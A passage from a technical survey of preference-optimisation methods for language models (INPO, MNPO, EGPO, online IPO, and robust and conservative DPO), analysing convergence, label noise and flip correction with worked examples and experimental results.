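The sequence of policies may not converge even if the loss in each round is unbiased. Chen and colleagues study repeated IPO with exact preference probabilities and exact updates. In their model, α is the current policy's weight in the reference, λ is the share of sampling that comes from the current policy, and β is the inverse of the regularisation strength. INPO corresponds to α = 1 − τ/η, λ = 1 and β = 1/η.

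For a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each winning probability is 1/2 + a, with a uniform reference, they prove that the policies oscillate around the equilibrium if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With INPO's values, this becomes η < τ/2 + a²/(6τ). For winning probabilities of 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so the greedy update (η = 0.1) oscillates, while η = 0.3 is stable near the equilibrium. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, exact updates would oscillate for any such cycle with winning probabilities above about 0.507. Their models may not have oscillated, because three rounds of ordinary training do not come close to exact updates.

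Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences. For INPO, τ must exceed half the spectral norm of the table with entries p(y≻y') − 1/2. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. The step size η cancels out. For A, B and C the condition is τ > 0.19. The updates tabulated earlier approach the Nash policy at τ = 0.1, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

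When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy may concentrate too much on the best responses. In a single round, moving μ towards the better responses can widen the margins between them. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where p(y≻y') = p(y'≻y'') = 0.8, IPO's margin between y and y' at τ = 1 is 0.25 under uniform μ and 0.28 when μ puts 0.8 on y, the best response. Self-play shifts μ this way automatically. Chen and colleagues prove that without a fixed reference (α = 1, or τ = 0 in INPO), the policy ends up producing only the top response, if each response in the ranking is strictly better than the next against at least one opponent.

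A fixed reference prevents the policy from collapsing completely, but a small τ lets it come very close. For the two summaries with p = 0.8, the Nash policy's margin is 0.3/τ, which is 180 at the τ Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments.

Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics on preference tables derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Each table covers four responses, and a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness, determines each pairwise probability. As α or βλ increased, oscillations grew on average among 118 cyclic tables, and the final policies moved towards a single response among 4,924 strongly transitive tables. The tables come from ratings of individual responses, so they do not show how often people's direct comparisons form cycles.

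Large steps are also harmful in experiments on language models. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO three times at each of four step sizes. They kept only the 70 per cent of pairs with the largest reward gaps. The table gives average AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, for INPO and for their own method, DENPO. The starting model scored 28.6 per cent.

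| η | INPO's label target, 1/(2η) | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 67 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 0.00375 | 133 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.001875 | 267 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.0009375 | 533 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

At the smallest η, INPO scored lower than the model it started from. The last two rows of the table also use a smaller τ, so the table does not isolate the effect of η. DENPO adds a term that rewards likelihood on the model's own recent responses, which keeps each new policy close to the last one. It also trains a second policy to search for informative responses.

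### Responses the current policy rarely produces

Drawing pairs from π_t makes the labels valid substitutes for win rates, but it also limits what they can reveal. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which the policy stays a constant distance from equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ))

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. At τ = 0.1 the exponential is about 12, but at τ = 0.0025, the value in the first row of the table, it is e^100. Proposition 6 holds throughout. The expected loss gives the right weight to an important rare response, but a dataset of realistic size never contains it.

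The theoretical version of their method, ENPO, uses an exploring policy to find such responses, and the number of samples it needs does not grow exponentially with 1/τ. Because the pairs do not come from the current policy, their labels cannot replace win rates against it. ENPO instead estimates each response's win rate using separate comparison responses from the current policy. In the analysis, the number of samples in round t grows roughly as t³.

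### Several opponents and other losses

Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO) extends INPO from one opponent to a group. Wu and colleagues define the target margin using a response's average win rate against several policies π_j. They then replace the win rates with a single label on a pair from π_t and claim that the resulting loss still differs from the original only by a constant.

The proof does not establish this, because it uses the win rate against π_t where the average over opponents should appear, then refers to INPO's algebra. The difficulty comes from having several opponents, since a label on a pair from π_t contains no information about how either response fares against any other policy. The several reference policies in MNPO's margin cause no difficulty, because each only changes the function u.

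The A, B, C example is a counterexample. Let π_t be uniform, and let the opponents be π_t and a policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The win-rate difference between A and B is 0.167 against π_t and −0.02 against the other policy, an average of 0.073. Labels on pairs drawn from π_t still lead to 0.167. Drawing both responses from an equal mixture of the two opponents would fix the argument, because the average win rate against several policies is the win rate against their mixture.

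The scale is also inconsistent. In Wu and colleagues' update, η multiplies the win rates, so the winner's target should be η/2. Their label loss instead uses INPO's 1/(2η), which equals η/2 only when η = 1.

The version of MNPO that uses past policies as opponents includes them in the loss only as references. It still collects its labels on pairs from π_t, so in effect it is INPO with more past policies in the loss. It may work well for that reason. Starting from Gemma-2-9B and with GPT-5-mini as judge, Wu and colleagues report 57.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1 and 48.0 for INPO. These scores do not show whether the labels estimate win rates against the whole group of opponents.

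*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) applies INPO's update to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It keeps the margin with two references but replaces the squared error with DPO's logistic loss. Proposition 6 no longer applies, because the logistic loss has a different minimiser. With independent pairs from the current policy, the two losses favour the same response in every pair, as DPO and IPO do, but the size of each step differs from that of the mirror-descent update motivating the method.

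## EGPO and online IPO: comparing against a separate opponent

INPO can use one label in place of two win rates only because the policy that generates the compared pairs is also the opponent. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) draws the pair from one distribution and the opponent from another.

### A third response as the opponent

Let ρ be the distribution of the pair (y,y') and μ the opponent distribution. The generalised IPO loss is

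L(π; ρ, μ) = E_{(y,y')∼ρ} ( h(y,y') − [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ )²

If ρ draws both responses independently from μ, this is IPO's regression-target loss. But ρ could also pair a human-written answer with a generated one, or the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

To estimate the loss, EGPO draws a third response y'' from μ. Judges compare y with y'' and y' with y'', and the difference between the two labels replaces the difference between the two win rates:

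D = I(y,y'') − I(y',y'')

S(π; ρ, μ) = E ( h(y,y') − D/τ )²

For a fixed pair, the first label averages p(y≻μ) over opponents and judges, and the second averages p(y'≻μ). The mean of D is therefore the correct win-rate difference, and the squared-error identity applies to each pair separately:

E[(h − D/τ)² | y,y'] = (h − [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ)² + Var(D | y,y')/τ²

Averaging over pairs gives S − L = E_ρ[Var(D | y,y')]/τ², which is the same for every policy when ρ and μ are fixed. IPO's proof assumes that y and y' are independent draws from one distribution and that the margin is a difference of scores, but neither assumption is necessary here. Zhou and colleagues prove that the corresponding gradients are equal by averaging over independent uniform pairs, as in IPO's algebra, but the result holds for any ρ.

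In the earlier A, B, C example, comparing A with B 80 per cent of the time raised IPO's A–B margin from 0.167 to 0.276. When a third response is drawn uniformly, each pair's target averages to the difference between its two responses' win rates. One policy fits all three averages exactly, so the weights on the pairs don't affect the result. A developer can select pairs using earlier verdicts, as long as D uses new labels.

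### The price of the third response

For the A–B pair at τ = 1, with a coin toss deciding any comparison of a response with itself, the two methods compare as follows:

| | IPO, one label | EGPO, third response |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2 | 3 |
| Labels | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the A–B target | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| Variance of the A–B target | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Allowed pairs | Independent draws from μ | Any |

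D can be −1, 0 or 1, so D² is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The mean of D² is therefore 0.633 + 0.467 − 2 × 0.307 = 0.487, where 0.307 is the chance that A and B both beat the same opponent. Subtracting the square of D's mean, 0.167², gives a variance of 0.459.

The judges account for 0.423 of this variance and the choice of opponent for only 0.036. The proof holds for any unbiased estimate of the preference probability, so a developer whose judge is a preference model can remove the judges' share by using the model's probabilities instead of labels.

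When the pairs are independent draws from the opponent distribution, IPO's single label per pair is the better choice. Averaged over the three pairs in the example, the mean squared distance between the target and the optimal margin is 0.22 for IPO and 0.47 for EGPO, and the gradient noise at the optimum is proportional to this distance. Because EGPO uses two labels per pair, IPO's noise is less than a quarter of EGPO's for the same number of labels. EGPO also generally requires new labels, because most stored datasets don't compare both responses with the same third response.

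### Pairs shape the update and the opponent sets the target

The gradient of the generalised loss shows what each distribution does. Suppose there are finitely many responses, each with its own logit θ(y), and the reference policy gives all of them positive probability. Hold ρ and μ fixed during differentiation, and write

r(y) = θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − p(y≻μ)/τ

The error on a pair is r(y) − r(y'), because the normalising constants cancel. Differentiating the squared errors gives

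∇L = 2Σ(ρ)r, with Σ(ρ) = E_ρ[(e_y − e_{y'})(e_y − e_{y'})ᵀ]

where e_y is the vector with 1 in the position of y and 0 elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues derive this identity for win rates. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, extend it to other targets and call Σ(ρ) a preconditioner, meaning a matrix that rescales the errors before each step.

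The opponent appears only in r, and the pair distribution only in Σ(ρ). If the pairs connect all the responses, the gradient is zero only when r takes the same value for every response. The log-ratio of each response then equals its win rate against μ divided by τ, plus a constant, which is the IPO optimum for that opponent. Changing ρ cannot move this point, but it does change the route. In the A, B, C example with uniform μ and τ = 1, the downhill direction from a uniform reference policy is:

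| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair equally often | +0.267 | −0.067 | −0.200 |
| A–B 80%, the others 10% each | +0.313 | −0.253 | −0.060 |

With the uneven pairs, training at first pushes B down much harder than C, although C has the lowest win rate. Both versions end at the same policy, but errors in C's logit relative to the other two shrink only 0.3 times as fast with the uneven pairs.

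A language model has no separate logit for each response, so its gradient includes another factor from the shared parameters. If the model can represent the target policy, that policy still minimises the loss. Otherwise, the model can only approximate it, and ρ determines which errors matter most.

Horwitz and colleagues replace the win rate with a measure of risk that gives extra weight to opponents against which a response does badly. This changes r but not Σ(ρ). The risk can't be estimated from a single label per opponent, because a response that wins half the time against every opponent produces the same distribution of labels as one that always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Estimating it requires preference probabilities for individual opponents. Even when these are exact, an estimate from m sampled opponents generally has a bias of order 1/m. Horwitz and colleagues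 track this bias during training and subtract it. In a simulated game with m = 15, their correction reduced the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Online IPO and the Nash policy

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduced online IPO, in which the current policy π both generates the pairs and serves as the opponent. The method applies IPO's practical loss to these pairs, each labelled once. Unlike INPO, it updates the generating policy after every gradient step.

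Training can settle only where the policy is the IPO optimum against itself. This is the condition for the Nash policy, so online IPO looks for the equilibrium that INPO approaches in rounds. The paper also shows that the expected gradient step points in the same direction as self-play, in which the policy climbs its own regularised payoff against a frozen copy of itself. In the notation used here, the gradient is

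−(4/τ) E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y) · (p(y≻π) − 1/2 − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])]

The paper has 2/τ instead of 4/τ because its proof counts each pair in only one order. The factor doesn't affect the direction, and the result holds for shared parameters as well as separate logits. Online DPO does not have this property. With two responses, online DPO's stationary points match those of the game only when judges are evenly split.

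With separate logits, Σ(ρ) also reveals a weakness of online IPO. When both responses come from π, the gradient for the logit of y is

4π(y)(r(y) − E_π[r])

If the policy produces a response once in a thousand samples, the error on that response therefore gets a weight of only one thousandth. The target is correct, but the policy may take a very long time to reach it.

A variant called IPO-MD draws both responses from a blend of the current and reference policies, proportional to π^(1−β)π_ref^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. When training converges, the blend itself is the Nash policy of a game with regularisation strength τ/(1−β). The experiments use β = 0.125, which makes the regularisation about 14 per cent stronger than τ.

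The experiments used a summarisation model with 770 million parameters, trained with a three-billion-parameter preference model as judge. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model, online IPO's summaries won 60.8 per cent of the time against online DPO's and equally often against those of an online version of SLiC. Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. Of the five regularisation strengths tried, 1 worked best for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, which roughly fits the factor of four between the two losses near the reference policy.

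Training weighted the loss for each order of the pair by the preference model's probability for that order, instead of sampling a label. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged but removes the noise from sampling labels. The results therefore do not show how online IPO behaves when each pair has only one noisy human label.

### Why gradients stop at the sampler

Online IPO treats the generated pairs as fixed data when it computes the gradient, although they came from the policy being trained. This appears in the paper as a stop-gradient around the sampler. Without the stop-gradient, the label-variance term would become part of what training minimises.

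For the three-response loss, write V_π(y,y') for the variance of D when the opponent comes from π. If the pairs also come from π, averaging the squared-error identity gives

S(π) = L(π) + (1/τ²) Σ π(y)π(y')V_π(y,y')

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Differentiating through the sampler adds the derivative of this sum to the gradient. The added term favours policies whose pairs and opponents produce less variable labels, whether or not those policies win more often. With the sampler fixed, the sum is a constant at each step and has no effect.

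The one-label version has the same problem, which is easy to calculate for the short and long summaries. Let q be the probability of the short one and p = 0.8. Pairs of different summaries have a label variance of 0.16, while a coin toss on two identical summaries has variance 0.25. The average is

0.25[q² + (1−q)²] + 0.16 × 2q(1−q) = 0.25 − 0.18q(1−q)

Dividing this by τ² gives a term that is lowest at q = 1/2. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the Nash policy has a margin of 3 and produces the short summary with probability 0.953. When the effect of π on the sampler is included, the policy that minimises S has a margin of about 1.3 and produces the short summary with probability 0.78. The regression-target loss L is still zero at a margin of 3, so the variance term causes the whole shift.

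Stopping the gradient makes training harder to monitor. Each step descends a loss defined by the current sampler, and the sampler changes slightly between steps, so the reported loss can rise even as the policy moves towards the equilibrium.

### EGPO's two-step update

EGPO uses the same game but looks one step ahead. It first applies INPO's mirror-descent update to the current policy π_t, which gives a provisional policy π̂. It then goes back to π_t and makes the actual update with the same formula, but using win rates against π̂:

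π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(sτ) π_t(y)^(1−sτ) exp(s·p(y≻π̂))

Here s is the step size, equal to 1/η in INPO's notation.

The look-ahead step matters most when preferences form a cycle. An example is rock-paper-scissors with winning probabilities of 0.8, a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.01 and s = 10/3. Near the equilibrium, each exact mirror-descent update increases the policy's distance from it by about 13 per cent, so the policy spirals outwards. Each EGPO update reduces the distance by about 16 per cent, because the provisional policy shows where the cycle is heading before the real update.

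Each of the two updates is a single gradient step on the generalised loss. If ρ draws both responses uniformly from a set of N responses, the gradient for each logit is 4/N times the deviation of r(y) from its average. Subtracting sτN/4 times this gradient from the logits gives exactly these updates, with μ = π_t in the first step and μ = π̂ in the second. INPO, by contrast, has to approximate the minimum of a new loss in every round, and the errors can accumulate.

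Sampling uniformly from all possible texts isn't useful, because almost all of them are gibberish. In their language-model experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead generate varied pairs from the current policy, sampling each token from the ten most likely at a high temperature. This changes Σ(ρ), so the step is no longer exactly EGPO's, but the target stays the same.

### Convergence with noisy win rates

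For the convergence proof, Zhou and colleagues add a random error to every estimated win rate. The errors have mean zero given the current policy, are independent across responses, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². If s is at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), then after T updates

E[KL(π*‖π_T)] ≤ (1 − sτ)^T KL(π*‖π₀) + 4σ² log(3N)/τ

where π* is the Nash policy and π₀ the starting policy. Without noise, the bound shrinks by a constant factor per update, which is eventually much faster than INPO's bound of order 1/T. Noise leaves this factor unchanged and adds an error term proportional to σ², which does not accumulate as training continues.

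The added term can still be large. With N = 10, τ = 0.1 and n independent labels for each response's win rate, σ² is at most 1/(4n) and the term is about 34/n. Starting from a uniform policy, the divergence from π* cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3, so the guarantee is uninformative unless n is at least 15. Smaller steps do not reduce the added term. Even with the largest allowed step size, halving the first term takes about 146 updates. For a language model, N is so large that the allowed step size is practically zero.

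The assumption about noise also doesn't match the three-response estimator. A sampled pair moves the logits of y and y' by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the errors in the two logits are not independent. The estimator gives the correct gradient on average, but the theorem doesn't cover training with individual sampled pairs.

### EGPO's results

Zhou and colleagues first simulated games with ten responses, random preferences and exact win rates. EGPO's distance from equilibrium fell exponentially, in line with the theorem. Its advantage was greatest at τ = 0.01, and plain mirror descent did about as well when regularisation was stronger. Online IPO with both responses from the current policy did not converge exponentially even with exact gradients, which is consistent with the small weight it gives to rare responses.

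Zhou and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, for ten passes over prompts from a safety dataset, with τ = 0.1. A second Gemma model, trained to predict preferences, served as the judge. For each method, they picked the two checkpoints that did best against the reference policy and compared them with those of the other methods. Nash-MD, one of the baselines, uses a blend of the current and reference policies as the opponent.

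| Method | Source of pairs | Opponent | Best win rate against π_ref | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Varied sampling | Current policy, then π̂ | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | Varied sampling | Blended policy | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Mirror descent | Varied sampling | Current policy | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Current policy | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |

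Mirror descent and online IPO have the same opponent, and therefore the same target, but mirror descent won 58 to 59 per cent of their direct comparisons. Its more varied pairs are a plausible reason. EGPO and mirror descent differ only in the look-ahead step, so comparing them tests that step most directly. EGPO's lead was smallest against magnetic preference optimisation, another game-based method, which it beat 50.6 to 53.1 per cent of the time.

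The same judge supplied the training signal and the final scores. It scored responses to only 100 test prompts, so the smallest leads could be sampling variation. Zhou and colleagues matched the number of passes over the data and acknowledge that EGPO effectively needs two iterations for each policy update.

Horwitz and colleagues later retrained EGPO and compared it with online IPO without the look-ahead step, using shared settings. They counted a response as a win only if it was both preferred and safer, and measured the win rate on the worst eighth of the prompts in each of four groups:

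| Prompts | EGPO, retrained | Without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| Helpfulness and safety in conflict | 32.4% | 33.8% |
| Most severe harms | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Mild harms | 41.2% | 50.8% |

The look-ahead step brought no consistent benefit here, and the reported uncertainties of 5 to 12 percentage points make most of the differences hard to interpret. The measure also differs from the average win rate that Zhou and colleagues reported, so the retest does not directly contradict their result. It suggests that the advantage of looking ahead depends on the training setup and the measure of success.

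## Robust DPO: correcting for randomly flipped labels

Every equality so far assumes that the recorded label averages to p(y≻y'), the preference probability the developer wants to model. Annotation mistakes break this assumption. *RE-PO*, a method for training on unreliable labels, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes of unreliability. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate the noise in preference data at 20 to 40 per cent, for both human and AI annotators. That range includes ambiguous comparisons, which aren't necessarily errors. If two readers in ten prefer the long summary, setting p = 0.8 for the short one already accounts for them.

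### The flip model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model errors as random flips. A judge reaches a verdict with mean p, and with probability ε < 1/2 the dataset records the opposite. The flip rate ε is the same for every prompt and pair. The recorded label then has mean

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

so flips pull every preference probability towards one half. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, p̃ is 0.74.

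DPO's loss splits into a divergence and an entropy whatever the label's mean. With flipped labels, ordinary DPO therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the loss for p̃, the probability after flipping, instead of the loss for the true p. For the two summaries, its average loss is lowest at τh = log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of 1.39. Strong preferences shrink the most because p̃ cannot exceed 1 − ε. At p = 0.99, the log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.11.

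Like majority voting, this uneven shrinkage can destroy a Bradley–Terry structure. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 16/17, flips at ε = 0.1 change the log-odds to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.76. The first two add up to 2.09, but a Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to the third.

### The corrected loss

Write L(observed) for DPO's loss on a record as it stands and L(reversed) for the loss with winner and loser swapped. Chowdhury and colleagues train on

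[(1 − ε) L(observed) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see that this is unbiased, suppose the judge chose y. Let A be DPO's loss when y is the winner and B its loss when y' is the winner. The dataset records y with probability 1 − ε and y' with probability ε, so the corrected loss averages

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε[(1 − ε)B − εA]} / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in B cancel. The coefficient of A, the loss on the unflipped label, is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1. Averaging over judges as well gives the cross-entropy between p and the policy's implied probability q, so the corrected loss has DPO's original target.

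The correction amounts to replacing the recorded label Ĩ with (Ĩ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which has mean p. At ε = 0.1, a recorded win counts as 1.125 and a recorded loss as −0.125. Neither value is a possible probability, but DPO's loss can still be computed with them because it is linear in the label.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced this correction for binary classification, and Nagarajan Natarajan is an author of both papers. The 2013 version allows a different flip rate for each class. It states the result for bounded losses, and DPO's loss is unbounded, but the proof uses only the two values A and B, so the result holds at any finite margin. The paper also shows that a convex loss stays convex after the correction if its second derivative is the same for both labels. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss does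 not.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed a different adjustment in 2023. Conservative DPO uses

(1 − ε) L(observed) + ε L(reversed)

This is label smoothing, which is common in classification and replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. Random flips already pull the average label toward 1/2, and smoothing pulls it further. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the average smoothed loss is lowest at an implied probability of 0.692, further from 0.8 than ordinary DPO's 0.74.

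The logistic function makes the three losses easy to compare. Write z = τh(y_w,y_l) for the recorded winner's scaled margin. Since −log σ(−z) = z − log σ(z), L(reversed) is L(observed) + z, and both adjustments reduce to adding a straight line to DPO's loss:

| For p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one record | L | L + εz | L − εz/(1 − 2ε) |
| Implied probability, unlimited labels | 0.74 | 0.692 | 0.80 |
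| Best τh, unlimited labels | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| Best z for a single label | None | 2.20 | None |
| Gradient weight at very large z | 0 | −0.1 | 0.125 |

Conservative DPO's smoothing is more useful for limiting overfitting on small samples than for correcting flips. With a single label, its loss is minimised at z = log[(1 − ε)/ε], so the margin stays finite, as it does under IPO. If a policy fits one label per pair exactly, with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, conservative DPO's implied probability is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the label, and its divergence from p averages 0.39. For DPO and robust DPO, the average grows without limit. A policy left at the reference would do better than all three, at 0.19, so smoothing at the flip rate is too weak here. The best smoothing rate is 0.356, which reduces the average to 0.15. It is much higher than the flip rate because one label is a poor guide to p even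 without flips.

### Variance and the error bound

For a given verdict, random flips give the corrected loss a variance of

ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)²

Chowdhury and colleagues instead report the variance after multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε, which removes the denominator, and note that this variance is bounded if the network's scores are bounded. The multiplication doesn't move the minimum, but it shrinks the gradient's signal and noise by the same factor. Without it, the factor in front of z² in the variance is 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and 6 at ε = 0.4.

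Their main theorem concerns log-linear policies, in which d adjustable weights on fixed features determine each response's score. It assumes that

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- flips occur at a known rate ε;
- the weights and features stay within fixed limits;
- the reference policy, which generates the pairs, produces responses that vary in every feature direction.

With n labelled pairs that also cover every feature direction, the error in the weights is then at most of order

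(1/(1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

leaving out a factor that depends on τ and on the flattest part of the logistic curve that the margins can reach. The gap in expected reward between the trained policy and the optimal one has the same order. Matching the guarantee for clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. For neural networks, the bound contains a further term that does not shrink as n grows.

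The limits on weights and features matter because they rule out infinite margins. Without them, unbiasedness offers little protection on a small dataset.

### What happens on one recorded label

The corrected loss on a single record is L − εz/(1 − 2ε). As z grows, L falls towards zero while the subtracted term grows without limit, so the corrected loss becomes negative and has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1, it is −0.62 at z = 5 and −2.5 at z = 20.

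DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin z grows, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO's gradient weight is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 and z = 5, DPO's weight is 0.007 and robust DPO's is 0.132. As z grows, robust DPO's weight approaches 0.125 rather than zero, so training keeps increasing the margin on a label it has already fitted, with nearly constant weight, even if that label is flipped. At ε = 0.4, the weight never falls below 2.

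Repeated labels help less than they do for DPO. DPO has a finite optimum for a pair as soon as one label disagrees with the rest, whereas robust DPO needs the share of labels for each response to exceed ε. With p = 0.8 and 16 labels, the chance of having no finite optimum is:

| Flip rate | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 51% |

Sharing across prompts reduces this risk, but if a large model can memorise individual records, doing so lowers the corrected loss more than it lowers DPO's.

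### For IPO, flips only change τ

Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction applies to other losses, including IPO's. Write h for the recorded winner's margin and a = 1/(2τ) for its target. Reversing the record changes (h − a)² to (h + a)², so the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)(h − a)² − ε(h + a)²]/(1 − 2ε) = h² − 2ah/(1 − 2ε) + a²

Completing the square gives

(h − a/(1 − 2ε))² + constant

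The correction therefore changes only the winner's target, from 1/(2τ) to 1/(2τ(1 − 2ε)). With τ = 0.1, the target rises from 5 to 6.25 at ε = 0.1 and to 25 at ε = 0.4. Ordinary IPO with τ multiplied by 1 − 2ε has the same gradient.

This is because IPO's margins are linear in the preference probabilities. Flips multiply every difference in win rates by 1 − 2ε, so uncorrected IPO learns the policy that unflipped labels would give at a regularisation strength of τ/(1 − 2ε). The ranking of log-ratios does not change. A developer who chooses τ by trial and error therefore already allows for uniform flips, even without knowing the flip rate. In DPO, flips shrink the log-odds by different proportions at different preference strengths, so no single change to τ can undo their effect.

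### The experiments on robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews from IMDb, an online film database, in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They generated four continuations of each opening, kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. Training used 10,000 pairs and ran for 1,000 steps:

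| Method | Labels | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clean | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 40% flipped | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 40% flipped | 0.90 |
| DPO | 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| IPO | 40% flipped | 0.82 |

They also applied the corrections to the reward model in RLHF. The final policy's mean reward was 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with no correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

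This task suits robust DPO unusually well. The classifier determines the winner of every pair, so p is always 1 and the correct margin is infinite. A loss that keeps moving the margin in response to every label does no harm if the average movement is in the right direction, and the mean reward includes no penalty for leaving the reference policy. IPO's low score may be partly due to the choice of τ, since correcting IPO for this flip rate requires dividing τ by five.

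The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues without adding any flips. The true flip rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values for robust DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. The scores are improvements over the starting model in the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses:

| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
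| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Robust DPO led in both cases, but ε was tuned for it and the same value was reused for conservative DPO. The results have no error bars, so the two-point lead over DPO on GPT-2 is weak evidence.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found no advantage for robust DPO over ordinary DPO. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 helpful–harmless examples and gave robust DPO the exact rate of the flips they had added. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, GPT-4o-mini preferred robust DPO's responses to the reference responses 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the figures were 55.2 and 55.5 per cent.

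### An unknown flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. Their validation measure, the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranks correctly, depends only on the sign of each margin. It can show which setting ranks pairs best, but not whether the margins have the right size.

A wrong value of ε matters most when it is too high. Suppose the true rate is 0.1, p = 0.8, and the pair has unlimited labels:

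| Assumed ε | Probability fitted by robust DPO | Best τh | Corrected IPO margin, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | None | Infinite | 2.00 |

At an assumed rate of 0.3, the corrected label has a mean of 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even unlimited data give no finite margin. Stronger preferences cause this problem at lower assumed rates. For p = 0.95, it occurs even at an assumed rate of 0.15.

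Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know ε by using a symmetric loss, which is a function ℓ of z for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. Averaging over flips gives

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

For some losses, random label flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the minimiser is the same for every flip probability ε below one half. Examples are the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side.

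Like the hinge loss, a symmetric loss recovers the majority's choice but not the strength of preference. For one pair, the average symmetric loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(z) plus a constant, where z is the scaled margin of y over y'. The average sigmoid loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the ranking is enough to improve on the reference policy's expected reward, provided that the preferences agree with a single reward ranking and the data are unlimited and cover every pair.

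They also claim that the method handles flips that depend on which response won, because randomly reordering each pair makes the two flip rates equal. The claim holds for an annotator who favours the first position, if each response is equally likely to appear there, but not for their motivating example, an annotator who favours one model's responses. Suppose 70 per cent of judges prefer model B's response to model A's, and the annotator reverses 40 per cent of B's wins but none of A's. B then wins only 42 per cent of the time in the data, whatever the order of presentation, so a symmetric loss will favour A.

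With random flips, the symmetric losses did well. On a synthetic task of choosing the image with the larger handwritten digit, with 40 per cent of the training labels flipped, the ramp loss reached 70.8 per cent accuracy and the sigmoid loss 68.8, against 58.3 for the logistic loss. The language-model results were closer:

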